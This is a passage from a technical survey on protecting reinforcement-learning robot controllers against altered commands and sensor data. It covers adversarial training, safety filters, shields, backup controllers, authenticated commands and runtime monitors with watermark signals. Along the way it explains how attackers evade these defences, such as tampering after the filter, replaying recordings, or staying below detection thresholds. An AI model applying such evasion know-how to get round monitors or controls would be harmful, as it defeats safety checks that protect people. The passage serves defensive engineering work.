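| Attacker's goals, under attack | 10.82 ± 3.01 | 6.04 ± 4.89 |
| Robot's own goals, under attack | 0.96 ± 0.85 | 5.72 ± 4.61 |
| Robot's own goals, no attack | 11.5 ± 1.97 | 9.44 ± 3.21 |

On average, the attacker's successes fell by 44% and the robot lost 18% of its normal performance, but individual policies may differ from these averages. The researchers chose five policies that were initially vulnerable. Three became robust and two did not, which is why the spread grew so much. The researchers then trained new adversaries against all five. These had little success against the three robust policies but still defeated the other two.

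That is encouraging, because it suggests the three had learned more than how to beat one opponent. It also means a defender can't run the training once and assume it worked. Each finished policy needs testing against a new adversary, and any that fail need more training.

### Why extreme commands help, and what they wear out

After fine-tuning, the three policies that became robust all gave many more commands at the ends of the permitted range, −1 or 1. Lee and colleagues had already found that untreated policies that did this were harder to steer.

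A simple example suggests why. An attacker who can add or subtract up to 1 can turn a policy's forward command of 0.3 into −0.7, which drives the robot backwards at a good speed. The same attacker can only reduce a forward command of 1 to 0, which leaves the robot coasting.

Lee and colleagues point out that constant switching between extremes adds friction and fatigue in the moving parts. A heater may tolerate this, but a gearbox that reverses at full torque many times a second won't last long. For a machine that runs all day and may never face an attack, the extra wear could easily cost more than the protection is worth.

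The habit may also weaken the controller's defence against false observations. Lee and colleagues note that earlier research on observation attacks found the opposite pattern, with policies resisting better when they respond smoothly to their inputs. If a tiny change in a sensor reading can flip a command from −1 to 1, an attacker with access to the sensors gains a lot. Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off on one machine, but a defender who trains against altered commands should check that false observations haven't become more dangerous.

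### Newer training methods

Since 2025, researchers have mostly worked on two weaknesses of the older methods: adversaries that overwhelm the learner, and the loss of normal performance.

One approach does without a separate adversary. RL algorithms commonly keep an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward that will follow command $a$ in state $s$. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a second estimate that assumes the worst about every later step:

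$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r + \gamma \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s',\,a'+\delta)$$

$s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's next command, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker can make to any part of that command. The same assumption applies at every later step, so the estimate accounts for attackers who plan ahead. The policy learns from a roughly equal mix of the two estimates, so performance without an attack still counts in training.

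All the tests were in simulation. Under the strongest attack, a two-legged walker trained with the new method scored 1,936, compared with 1,415 for the best alternative. That gap is no larger than its standard error, so the result alone could be due to chance. The scores for a one-legged hopper, 2,575 against 1,852, are firmer evidence. The training did not reduce either robot's performance in normal conditions, but the walker still scored 59% lower under attack than without one. The strongest attack also used the same kind of worst-case estimate as the training, which may have favoured the new method.

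The paper also reports tests of the two models of Tessler and colleagues. On a four-legged robot with no attack, the better one scored 705, compared with 5,548 for ordinary training. Researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so the true gap may be smaller.

Another approach suits policies that learn from recordings. Such training is safer because the robot doesn't have to experiment, but it keeps the policy close to the recorded commands. If a tampered joint delivers only 70% of the torque requested, the policy must request a torque of 0.86 to get 0.6, and the recordings may contain no such command. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) therefore first trains the policy on recordings, then fine-tunes it in a simulator that alters its commands in some episodes.

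Scores in these tests are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. A simulated four-legged robot's score under attack rose from −21.0 to 91.6, and its normal score also rose. The same robot trained under attack from the start reached only 24.0, which fits what Lee and colleagues found. A one-legged hopper's score under attack rose from 13.7 to 83.5, but its normal score fell from 111.1 to 84.3.

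To limit that loss, the researchers raised the share of attacked episodes when the policy did well and lowered it when the policy did poorly. With this adjustment, the hopper's normal score was 100.2 after one million steps of fine-tuning, 75.0 after two million and 97.5 after three million. The adjustment seems to help, but the result depends a good deal on when training stops.

The attacks in this study multiplied each joint's command by a factor that stayed the same for a whole episode. A command of zero remained zero, so the attacker could never move a joint that the policy was holding still. Training did not expose the policies to an attacker who adds torque or changes tactics partway through an episode.

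*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid's controller against an adversary that learns when to attack. The adversary can alter the robot's observations, commands and joint torques, but it is penalized for every step on which it does so. It learned to attack when the robot was about to climb stairs and not when it was on flat ground. Constant attacks made policies overcautious and hurt their normal performance more than selective attacks did. If the penalty was too high, the adversary hardly attacked and the policy learned little.

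Zhang and colleagues compared adversarial training with domain randomization in simulation. A policy trained on randomly varied robots succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random variation and in none under the selective attack. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 95.7% of runs under the same attack.

Of the newer studies, only this one has results from hardware. On a real Unitree G1, with 20 attempts per terrain, success rose from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes. Those trials tested difficult terrain without altering the robot's commands. They show that a policy trained under attack can work well on a real machine, but its resistance to tampering has been demonstrated only in simulation.

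*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) discourages excessive force in another way. It scores the adversary by dividing the controller's accumulated cost by the accumulated square of the force the adversary applies. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the score only if the cost more than quadruples. The adversary therefore has less reason to overwhelm the learner, and no one has to choose a penalty by hand.

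Tests of the method used simulated carts that balance poles, with 20 random seeds. With two linked poles and a steady sideways force of 4 units, the poles fell in 8% of episodes under the method's policy and in 54% to 100% under five other methods. At a force of 6, just above the adversary's limit of 5 in training, they fell in 78% of episodes under the method's policy. With a single pole, which is easier to balance, the method gave little benefit, and its normal cost was about three times that of ordinary training.

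The forces acted on the poles, so these results provide little direct evidence about altered commands. Lee and Lee also caution that their ratio gives no formal guarantee of robustness. On the single pole, they found that the models of Tessler and colleagues performed poorly in normal use, with a cost of 4.24 with replacement and 8.17 with blending, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues had trouble with the same kind of task themselves, so careless tuning by Lee and Lee probably doesn't fully explain the poor performance.

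### When the training is worth having

Adversarial training can greatly reduce the effect of changes that resemble those in training, but protection against other changes is less certain. In the study that began with recordings, policies generally coped best with the kind of interference they had been trained against. A hopper fine-tuned with random changes scored 57.4 under deliberate attack, compared with 83.5 for one trained against deliberate attacks. A defender therefore has to guess what an attacker will be able to do, and cannot tell from the finished policy whether the guess was wrong.

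This training often reduces normal performance, but not always. The loss was 18% for Lee and colleagues' robots and 24% for the hopper that began with recordings, while some of the newer methods produced a small gain. Even a moderate loss matters, because most machines spend nearly all their time free from attack. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned robot reached about two fewer of its own goals per episode in normal use and nearly five more under attack. By these figures, it would reach more goals on average only if it were under attack more than 30% of the time.

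A sensible owner would stop using a robot in that situation. The training has to be justified by the harm it prevents, so the case for it is much stronger for a drone over a crowd than for a robot that carries laundry. The case is also stronger if the policy has to cope with worn motors or rough ground anyway, since the same training may help with those too.

The protection from training disappears as the attacker's share of control grows. In the blending model with $\alpha = 0.5$, an adversary that commands −1 turns the policy's strongest forward command into 0, so training cannot make the motor go forwards. At $\alpha = 1$ the policy's command has no weight, so training makes no difference. An intruder who controls a robot's movement computer, as in the attacks on the Unitree G1, may well have that much control. Stopping such an intruder requires equipment outside the policy that can limit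 or restore the commands before they reach the motors.

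## Limiting what a controller may command

After adversarial training, a policy can still send any command the actuators accept. Other safeguards restrict the commands. Constrained RL trains the policy to stay within a limit, and a safety filter checks each command while the machine runs and replaces any that would break a safety rule.

### A limit on average cost

In constrained RL, the designers measure danger separately from the reward, as a cost. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the cost might be 1 for each time step above the limit and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J_r$ among those whose expected cost $J_c$ stays within a limit $d$:

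$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of solving this, which combines reward and cost in a single score:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training raises $\lambda$ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is within the limit.

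An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. With the multiplier $\lambda$ at 0, the first policy scores higher, 90 to 70. With $\lambda = 3$, the first scores 90 − 3 × 4 = 78 and the second, safer policy scores 70 + 3 × 3 = 79. Training switches to the safer policy when $\lambda$ is just under 3, a value that designers who set a fixed penalty would have to guess in advance. However, the multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so training includes violations and is best done in a simulator.

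A limit on the average cost doesn't rule out a disaster in a single run. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost limit of 25 that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is within the limit, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. If the cost counts collisions, an average limit of 0.01 per run would allow 100 collisions a day among 1,000 robots that each make ten runs a day. When the policy is a neural network, the method doesn't guarantee that even the average stays within the limit.

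*Safe Score Matching* (2026) replaces the average with a condition that must hold at every step, which suits collisions much better. The condition is still a training goal, and the policy may not satisfy it in new situations.

### Safety-trained controllers under attack

Constrained training also assumes that the policy's observations are true. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested safety-trained controllers on falsified observations. The attacker could not see the policy's weights or try out inputs on it, but had 20 recordings of safe runs for each controller and a simulator of the same task. The attacker used these to learn which states a safe controller avoids, then searched for small changes to the observations that would lead the machine towards those states.

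The table gives the average number of steps per episode on which the controller broke its safety rule, with the largest changes reported for each task. Episodes last up to 1,001 steps on the road task and 300 on the others.

| Simulated task | Safety rule | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a circular course | Stay within side boundaries | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car in a corridor | Stay inside and below a speed limit | 0.10 | 256.62 |
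| Drone on a circular course | Stay within side boundaries | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| Drone in a corridor | Stay inside and below a speed limit | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| Car on a road | Stay below a speed limit | 0.01 | 11.93 |

Fan and colleagues tried three sizes of change on each task. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and size, the attack caused more violations than random changes of the same permitted size. In the driving task, the car's reward fell only from 256.5 without an attack to 246.7 under the strongest one, so an operator who watched only the reward would probably have noticed nothing. Keeping the recordings secret may not help much, because recordings of a different controller doing the same task generally worked about as well.

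The researchers also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, typically after about a third of the run. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 with random changes. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the software that processes the camera image, and did not test attacks through the camera itself.

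Adversarial training reduced violations for the car on the circular course from 96.8 per episode to between 65 and 72, but raised them for the drone in the corridor from 65.6 to between 108 and 259. Training the policy to give similar commands for similar observations worked better. The best version cut violations to 0.8 per episode for the car and zero for the drone, though this kind of training roughly halved the drone's normal reward. Some car policies that drove more slowly through the corridor had no violations under the smaller attacks and 29 to 68 per episode under the largest, compared with 257 for the standard policy. Their normal reward was 7% to 15% lower. Slower driving leaves a margin for error, and a safety filter can enforce a margin on every command, whatever the policy has learned.

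### Shields built from formal rules

A shield is a safety filter that engineers derive from a formal rule and a model of the machine's surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed building shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the drone never enters a building".

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to build a shield using the example of a delivery drone on a map of square cells. The model includes all the cells each command could take the drone to, including those the wind might push it into. An algorithm marks the cells that contain buildings. It then marks every cell from which the wind could push the drone into a marked cell whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until there are no more cells to mark. In flight, the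 shield blocks any command that could take the drone into a marked cell.

If the model is right and the drone starts in an unmarked cell, it will never hit a building. This guarantee is often unrealistic, so some shields allow a small risk. They permit a command if the chance of a crash over the next few steps can still be kept below a threshold. In one simulation, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and the policy learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield.

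The risk can add up, though. Suppose a command has a 10% chance of causing a crash, and the shield allows a risk of 10% over four steps. Using the command once is within the limit. But this kind of shield counts only future risk, so each time the drone avoids a crash, the shield permits the command again. A policy that uses it at all four steps has a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% chance of crashing. An attacker who chooses the commands sent to the shield could repeat the command on purpose.

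The shield's guarantee holds only if its model is correct. If the map omits a power line, the shield will let the drone fly into it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that shields usually require knowledge of how the machine and its surroundings behave, which engineers seldom have. The paper's version accepts a range for the probability of each outcome and protects against the worst case within those ranges. It can still fail if a true probability lies outside its range.

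Altered commands can make the model wrong too, because a drone commanded to fly north may fly east. A designer could add the attacker's possible diversions to the model, as with the wind, and the shield would then keep the drone further from buildings. But if the attacker can substitute any command at any time, the algorithm may mark every cell, in which case no shield exists.

### Barrier functions

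Dividing the world into cells works less well for a machine that moves smoothly and has many joints. A control barrier function, $h$, instead measures how far the machine is from breaking a rule. It is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter restricts how quickly $h$ may shrink. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition for a controller that works in time steps:

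$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_t)$$

Here $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the policy's command would break this condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

Suppose a machine must stay 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. The barrier function $h$ is the spare distance, and with $\rho = 0.8$ it may shrink by at most 20% in each step of 0.1 seconds. At 0.7 metres, $h$ is 0.2 metres and may fall by 0.04 metres in one step, so the filter allows an approach at 0.4 m/s. After that step $h$ is 0.16 metres, and the filter allows 0.32 m/s. The machine keeps slowing as it approaches and never reaches the limit. At 2.5 metres the filter would allow 4 m/s, so the filter rarely interferes when the person is far away.

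The filter needs the person's position, a model of how the machine responds to a command, and the limits of the machine's actuators. Given these, it guarantees that $h$ never falls below zero, as long as some command always satisfies the condition. Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that engineers often assume such a command always exists when they should prove it.

The example is an easy case because it ignores inertia. A machine that moves at speed $v$ and can decelerate at no more than $a$ needs a distance of at least $v^2/2a$ to stop. If the machine in the example could decelerate at only 0.3 m/s², it would need 0.27 metres to stop from 0.4 m/s but would have only 0.2 metres available. It would come too close even though the filter had approved its speed.

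In Kim's simulations, a robot that could change its velocity instantly never hit an obstacle in 100 trials, even with a crude filter that only checked whether its next position was clear. Robots with inertia and a similarly crude filter collided in 87% to 93% of trials. A barrier filter prevented all collisions when it was set to slow the robot early, but when its settings allowed a faster approach, up to 82% of trials ended in a collision. Kim notes that a run of trials without a collision doesn't prove a filter safe.

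Collisions are harder still to prevent in crowds. Kim's filter reduced the collision rate from 19.4% to 10.8% among 20 moving obstacles. When several obstacles are close, moving away from one can mean moving towards another, and there may be no command that satisfies every condition.

A policy can also come to depend on its filter. Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting anything. A policy trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% of tests with the filter on but only 38.7% with it off, compared with 51.4% for a policy that never had a filter. An attacker who can switch off the filter may therefore do more harm than if the designers had trained the policy without it. Penalising the policy during training whenever the filter intervened raised its success without the filter to 92.7%, so the penalty is a sensible precaution.

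### A filter on a real robot arm

In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter on a real robot arm that picked up objects and dropped them into a bin. The arm's policy had learned by copying people, not by RL, but the filter works on a policy's output regardless of how the policy learned. At each step, the filter checks about a thousand nearby arm positions in a simulation, finds a region with very few collisions, and shortens the next movement if necessary to stay inside it.

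The researchers put an obstacle in the arm's usual path and made 25 runs in each setting.

| Setting | Task completed | Runs with a collision | Time per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 64% | Not applicable | 48.9 s |
| Obstacle, no filter | 52% | 100% | 53.7 s |
| Obstacle and filter | 44% | 0% | 96.6 s |

The fall from 52% to 44% is a difference of only two runs, so it could be chance. The extra time is a clearer drawback. Some runs failed because the policy kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle and the filter kept moving it away. Every run without the filter had a collision, so having none in 25 runs with it is a strong result, though still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%.

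In a separate demonstration, a person used a hand controller to try to steer the arm into obstacles, and the filter prevented the collisions. This resembles an attack in which the policy's commands are altered before they reach the filter. The filter needs to know where the obstacles are, and Beaudin and colleagues leave moving obstacles, such as people, to future work.

### A simple controller in reserve

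Some designs replace the whole controller when it becomes dangerous. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of such a design: a high-performance controller (which may be a learned policy), a simpler controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* with a pole that a motor balances upright. They used the equations of motion to estimate a region of angles and speeds from which the simple controller could bring the pole back upright. If the pole leaves this region, the simple controller takes over. It hands control back only when the pole is close to upright again, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

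The guarantee covers only the region from which the simple controller can recover. If the model overestimates this region, the switch to that controller comes too late. A single violent command could also carry the pole out of the region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues say that a full guarantee requires predicting the next state. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

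In another test, a policy trained by RL drove a rover along a 20-metre corridor. The rover's computer ran two isolated systems. One contained the policy and had internet access. The other had no internet access and contained the simple controller and the connections to the motors and to a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. As the rover neared a wall or an obstacle, the simple controller capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it.

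The policy normally commanded at most 1 m/s. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled its commands, which allowed up to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more than usual, but the simple controller slowed it near the walls, and it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. In another test, the rover drove straight at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s and stopped in time.

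These were individual runs, so they don't give a success rate. The researchers set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. On a floor with half the grip, the rover would need about twice the distance to stop, and the same limits might fail.

### Where the limit has to be

The simulated attack on the rover changed commands before they reached the simple controller. In the barrier example, suppose the policy always commands the highest speed the filter permits and an attacker adds 0.5 m/s towards the person. If the attacker adds it before the filter, the filter receives a command of 0.9 m/s, cuts it to 0.4 m/s, and the attack has no effect.

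If the attacker adds it after the filter, the machine comes too close in the third step:

| Step | Filter allows | Machine moves at | Spare distance $h$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.200 m |
| 1 | 0.400 m/s | 0.900 m/s | 0.110 m |
| 2 | 0.220 m/s | 0.720 m/s | 0.038 m |
| 3 | 0.076 m/s | 0.576 m/s | −0.020 m |

A limit on commands protects only against tampering that occurs before the limit is applied. The attack on the RAVEN II surgical robot succeeded because it changed motor commands after the safety check.

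A larger margin can offset some tampering that happens after the filter. If the filter in the example can order the machine to back away, the machine eventually settles 0.25 metres from the person, where the retreat cancels the attack. A designer who knew that an attacker could add at most 0.5 m/s could therefore set the filter's limit at 0.75 metres to keep the machine 0.5 metres away. The larger margin doesn't help against an attacker who can replace the command entirely.

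The filter's own measurements also need protection. If an attacker adds 0.3 metres to every distance reading, the filter will allow the machine to come within 0.2 metres of the person. The car that Fan and colleagues attacked on the road had a speed filter in its controller, and they altered the observations for the whole controller. The rover's design was better in this respect because the lidar was connected to the protected system.

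This is a reason to put limits as close to the actuator as possible. A motor drive, the electronics that supply a motor with current, can cap speed and torque regardless of the command it receives. The cap helps only if nobody can change it over the network that carries the commands. A hardware interlock is a switch or relay that cuts the power when a fixed condition occurs, such as a safety gate opening, without involving the control computer.

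Authenticating commands protects the link between the control computer and the drive. The control computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from each command and sends the code with the command. The drive has the same key and rejects any command whose code doesn't match. Each message also needs a counter, or an attacker could record a valid command and send it again later. The code can be short. With a 32-bit code, an attacker who made 1,000 guesses a second would need about 50 days on average to get one false command accepted, and the drive could stop the machine long before that.

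| Where the attacker changes commands | Filter on the control computer | Authenticated commands | Fixed cap in the motor drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | Blocks unsafe ones | No help | Limits the harm |
| Between the control computer and the drive | No help | Drive rejects them | Limits the harm |
| Anywhere on a hijacked control computer | No help | No help, as the attacker can use the key | Limits the harm |
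| Inside the drive | No help | No help | No help |

The third row covers an intruder who has taken over a robot's movement computer, as in the attacks on the Unitree G1. Authentication would give a false sense of security in that case. An interlock outside the drive can still help in the case described in the last row.

A fixed cap is cruder than a filter. A drive that limits a robot to 1 m/s applies the same limit whether or not anyone is standing in front of the robot, and a cap low enough to be safe beside a person may make the robot uselessly slow elsewhere. A reasonable design uses a filter for normal work and sets the cap at the highest speed the job ever needs.

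### Small, gradual changes

Critics object that interlocks miss small, gradual changes. An attacker who opens a valve slightly further each day may never send a command that a limit on the valve would reject. A limit on how quickly commands may change doesn't help either, because the attacker changes them slowly.

The objection is much weaker when the limit applies to the dangerous quantity itself. A float switch at the top of a tank closes the inlet at the same water level however quickly or slowly the tank fills. On the water-tank rig, an independent float switch could have stopped the pumps before a tank overflowed, as long as the attacker couldn't alter its signal.

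Some harm builds up without any single reading becoming dangerous. Suppose a pump normally adds 1 litre of a chemical per hour and its drive allows up to 3. An attacker who sets it to 2 litres per hour never exceeds the limit but doubles the daily dose from 24 litres to 48. A separate meter that stops the pump after 30 litres in a day would act after 15 hours. A tighter daily limit would act sooner, but would also stop the plant more often on days when it really needed more of the chemical.

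There may be no suitable quantity to limit in order to prevent wear or poor product quality. Interlocks can prevent an explosion or a collision, but not months of unnoticed damage by patient attackers like those at Natanz. A defender can find such damage only by comparing what the machine does with what its commands should have produced.

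## Detecting and correcting altered commands while the machine runs

A runtime monitor continuously predicts how the machine should respond to each command, measures how it does respond, and raises an alarm or corrects the command if the two differ. It can catch tampering that stays within every fixed limit, but wind, wear and heavy loads also make a machine depart from the prediction.

### Adding up small disagreements

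The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) explains that noise makes the residual fluctuate around zero, and that a monitor can detect an attack that visibly changes this pattern.

Suppose an attacker tilts a hovering drone three degrees further than the policy intended. The extra tilt accelerates the drone sideways at about 0.5 m/s², so after a fiftieth of a second it is moving 0.01 m/s faster than predicted. If noise typically shifts each residual by 0.05 m/s, a single check reveals nothing. But the attack pushes every residual in the same direction, while independent noise partly cancels out:

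| Checks | Time | Total shift from the attack | Typical total from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.01 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 25 | 0.5 s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 100 | 2 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 400 | 8 s | 4.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

The attack is unmistakable after eight seconds, but without feedback the drone would have drifted one metre after two seconds and 16 metres after eight.

A monitor that simply added up residuals for ever would eventually raise an alarm by chance. The usual remedy is a cumulative sum that cannot fall below zero:

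$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k)$$

The designer chooses $z_k$ so that it is negative on average in normal operation and positive under attack. For the drone, $z_k$ could be the sideways residual minus 0.005 m/s, with a second sum for the opposite direction. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) uses this method to check the reported positions of cars at a junction. In that paper, $z_k$ is the distance between a car's reported position and the nearest place it could have reached, minus a small constant.

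To detect altered commands, the monitor must predict the machine's motion from the command the policy output. If it reads from memory after the attacker has changed the command there, the prediction will match the actual motion, and the residual, the difference between the two, will stay near zero.

Some attacks go undetected because they do no damage. In *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the controller compensated for a small change to its commands, and the system performed as well as before. The dangerous attacks do damage while barely changing the residual, as the altered pumping did on the water-tank rig.

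Dong and Teixeira design their detector around such attacks. They consider an attacker who adds a constant error to some of the sensors, and find the error that is hardest to detect among those that do a given amount of damage. They then tune the detector to make that error as visible as possible. For one sensor, their measure of visibility is the ratio of the residual's shift to the noise, squared and then halved. A shift half as large as the noise scores 0.125, and a shift twice as large as the noise scores 2.

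### Wind, wear and heavier loads

A steady wind that accelerates the drone at 0.5 m/s² produces the same residual as the attacker's three degrees of tilt. A worn motor that delivers 95% of the requested thrust looks like an attack that multiplies the motor's command by 0.95. A drone carrying an unexpectedly heavy parcel climbs as if an attacker had reduced its thrust.

The detector in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines rules for normal flight with models that look for unusual data. In heavy wind that the drone could still fly through, the rules flagged almost all the anomalies, while the models found very few. The rules alone caught 28% of the anomalies involving the actuators. An alarm from such a detector is good evidence of something unusual but weak evidence of an attack.

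Extra measurements can separate some of the causes. A wind sensor helps identify gusts, and a motor's current and speed may show that it is worn. Timing also helps, since a load normally changes when the machine picks something up. A designer can also let the monitor learn the current wind or wear and subtract it from the residual, but the monitor may then learn to accept an attacker's change if it increases slowly enough. An attacker can also wait for a windy day, when gusts may hide the change.

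### A secret test signal

An attacker who can falsify measurements can also avoid detection by replaying old readings from normal operation, as one version of Stuxnet did. To expose the replay, the machine can add small random changes to its own commands and check whether the measurements respond to them. Engineers call this dynamic watermarking.

*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) gives the simplest case, a machine with one measurement $y$ and one command $u$:

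$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,(u_t + e_t) + w_t$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ describe the machine, $w_t$ is noise, and $e_t$ is the test signal, a secret random addition that the actuator generates. The monitor uses $e_t$ to predict $y_{t+1}$. If the measurements are genuine, the residual is the noise $w_t$, which is independent of $e_t$. A replayed recording contains the response to old test signals but not to the current one, so the residual also contains $-b\,e_t$. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains that this makes the residual correlate with the test signal.

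Suppose $b = 1$ and the test signal switches at random between +0.1 and −0.1. The monitor multiplies each residual by the test signal and averages the results. The average tends to zero if the measurements are genuine and to −0.01 if they are replayed. If individual products typically vary by about 0.02, the average of 100 of them varies by only about 0.002, so two seconds of checks are enough to make the replay obvious.

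A stronger signal reveals an attack sooner but also shakes the machine more. *DynaMark* (2025) uses RL to adjust the signal's strength on industrial machine tools. The mathematics also depends heavily on the linear equation above, and *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that extending it to nonlinear machines is not straightforward.

In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) replace the equation with a neural network. They simulated a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The network compresses each camera image to 64 numbers and predicts how these numbers will change over the next four frames, given the commands and the test signal. In the attack, the controller and the monitor receive recorded images while the real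 arm keeps moving.

| Result in 30 simulated runs | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected (test signal) | 0 | 29, after a median of 1.23 s |
| Normal runs wrongly flagged (test signal) | 0 | 6 |
| Replays in which the robot came within 3 cm of the person (automatic stop) | 20 | 0 |

In the remaining replay, the monitor raised a false alarm before the attack began. The test signal made detection possible, but few factories would accept a monitor that wrongly flags one normal run in five.

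The method also works only if the attacker doesn't know the test signal. An intruder on the computer that generates it could calculate the right response and forge that too, which is a good reason to generate the signal in the actuator. A test signal helps little if the attacker only adds a constant to the commands, because the machine still responds to the random changes, so the ordinary residual has to reveal that attack.

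### Eighteen false alarms an hour

A small error rate produces many false alarms when the monitor checks often. The simulated quadcopter in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) runs the PX4 flight software, which sends position and velocity estimates 50 times a second. A monitor that checked each update would make 180,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, the operator would get 18 false alarms an hour. The rules in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* had a false-positive rate of 2.33%, which at 50 checks a second would mean about 70 false alarms a minute.

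Reducing false alarms to one per 1,000 hours requires a rate of about 1 in 180 million checks. If the noise followed a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise from about 3.9 standard deviations to 5.8. It would have to rise further in practice, because real disturbances produce large residuals far more often than a bell curve predicts.

Requiring two alarms in a row would add only 0.02 seconds of delay. If the checks were independent, the chance of two consecutive false alarms would be 1 in 100 million, or about one every 23 days of flying. But a gust that lasts a second affects 50 checks in a row, so the real improvement would be much smaller. A designer should therefore measure the average time between false alarms on long recordings of normal operation, including bad weather and worn parts, rather than calculate it from the error rate of a single check. Parameshwaran and colleagues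 set their alarm threshold by the average number of checks between false alarms. Their monitor checks once every four camera frames, or 7.5 times a second, so one false alarm an hour would correspond to an average of 27,000 checks.

Raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss more attacks. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) prove that their algorithm seldom misses an attack, but only when the attacker's interference exceeds a certain minimum. An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it.

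Even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a drone suffers one attack in 10,000 flying hours, and its monitor catches every attack but gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Ten out of eleven alarms will be false, so the drone's response will usually be unnecessary.

### When an attacker can forge convincing feedback

The methods described so far use a model of the machine, but many RL controllers learn only an estimate of future reward, $Q(x,u)$, for command $u$ in state $x$. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) ask when such a controller can detect an attacker who sits between it and the machine.

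The attacker first watches the system and learns how often each command leads from one state to another. The attacker then takes over the machine and sends the controller forged states that follow this learned model. The system has a finite number of states and commands, and the controller's estimates of $Q$ are wrong by at most $\bar\epsilon$.

After each step, the detector calculates how far the result departed from the controller's expectations:

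$$d = \hat Q(x,u) - r - \gamma \hat V(x')$$

$\hat Q$ is the controller's estimate, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\hat V(x')$ is the estimated value of the next state under the best command. The detector averages $d$ separately for each pair of state and command. Without an attack, each average should settle within $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ of zero, because $\hat Q$ may be wrong by up to $\bar\epsilon$ and the discounted $\hat V$ by up to $\gamma\bar\epsilon$. The detector declares an attack if any well-tested average is further from zero than this.

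How far an attack moves these averages depends on the attacker's mistakes. Let $p$ be the true probability of each next state, $\hat p$ the attacker's version, and $V$ the true value of a state. The minimum value drift is

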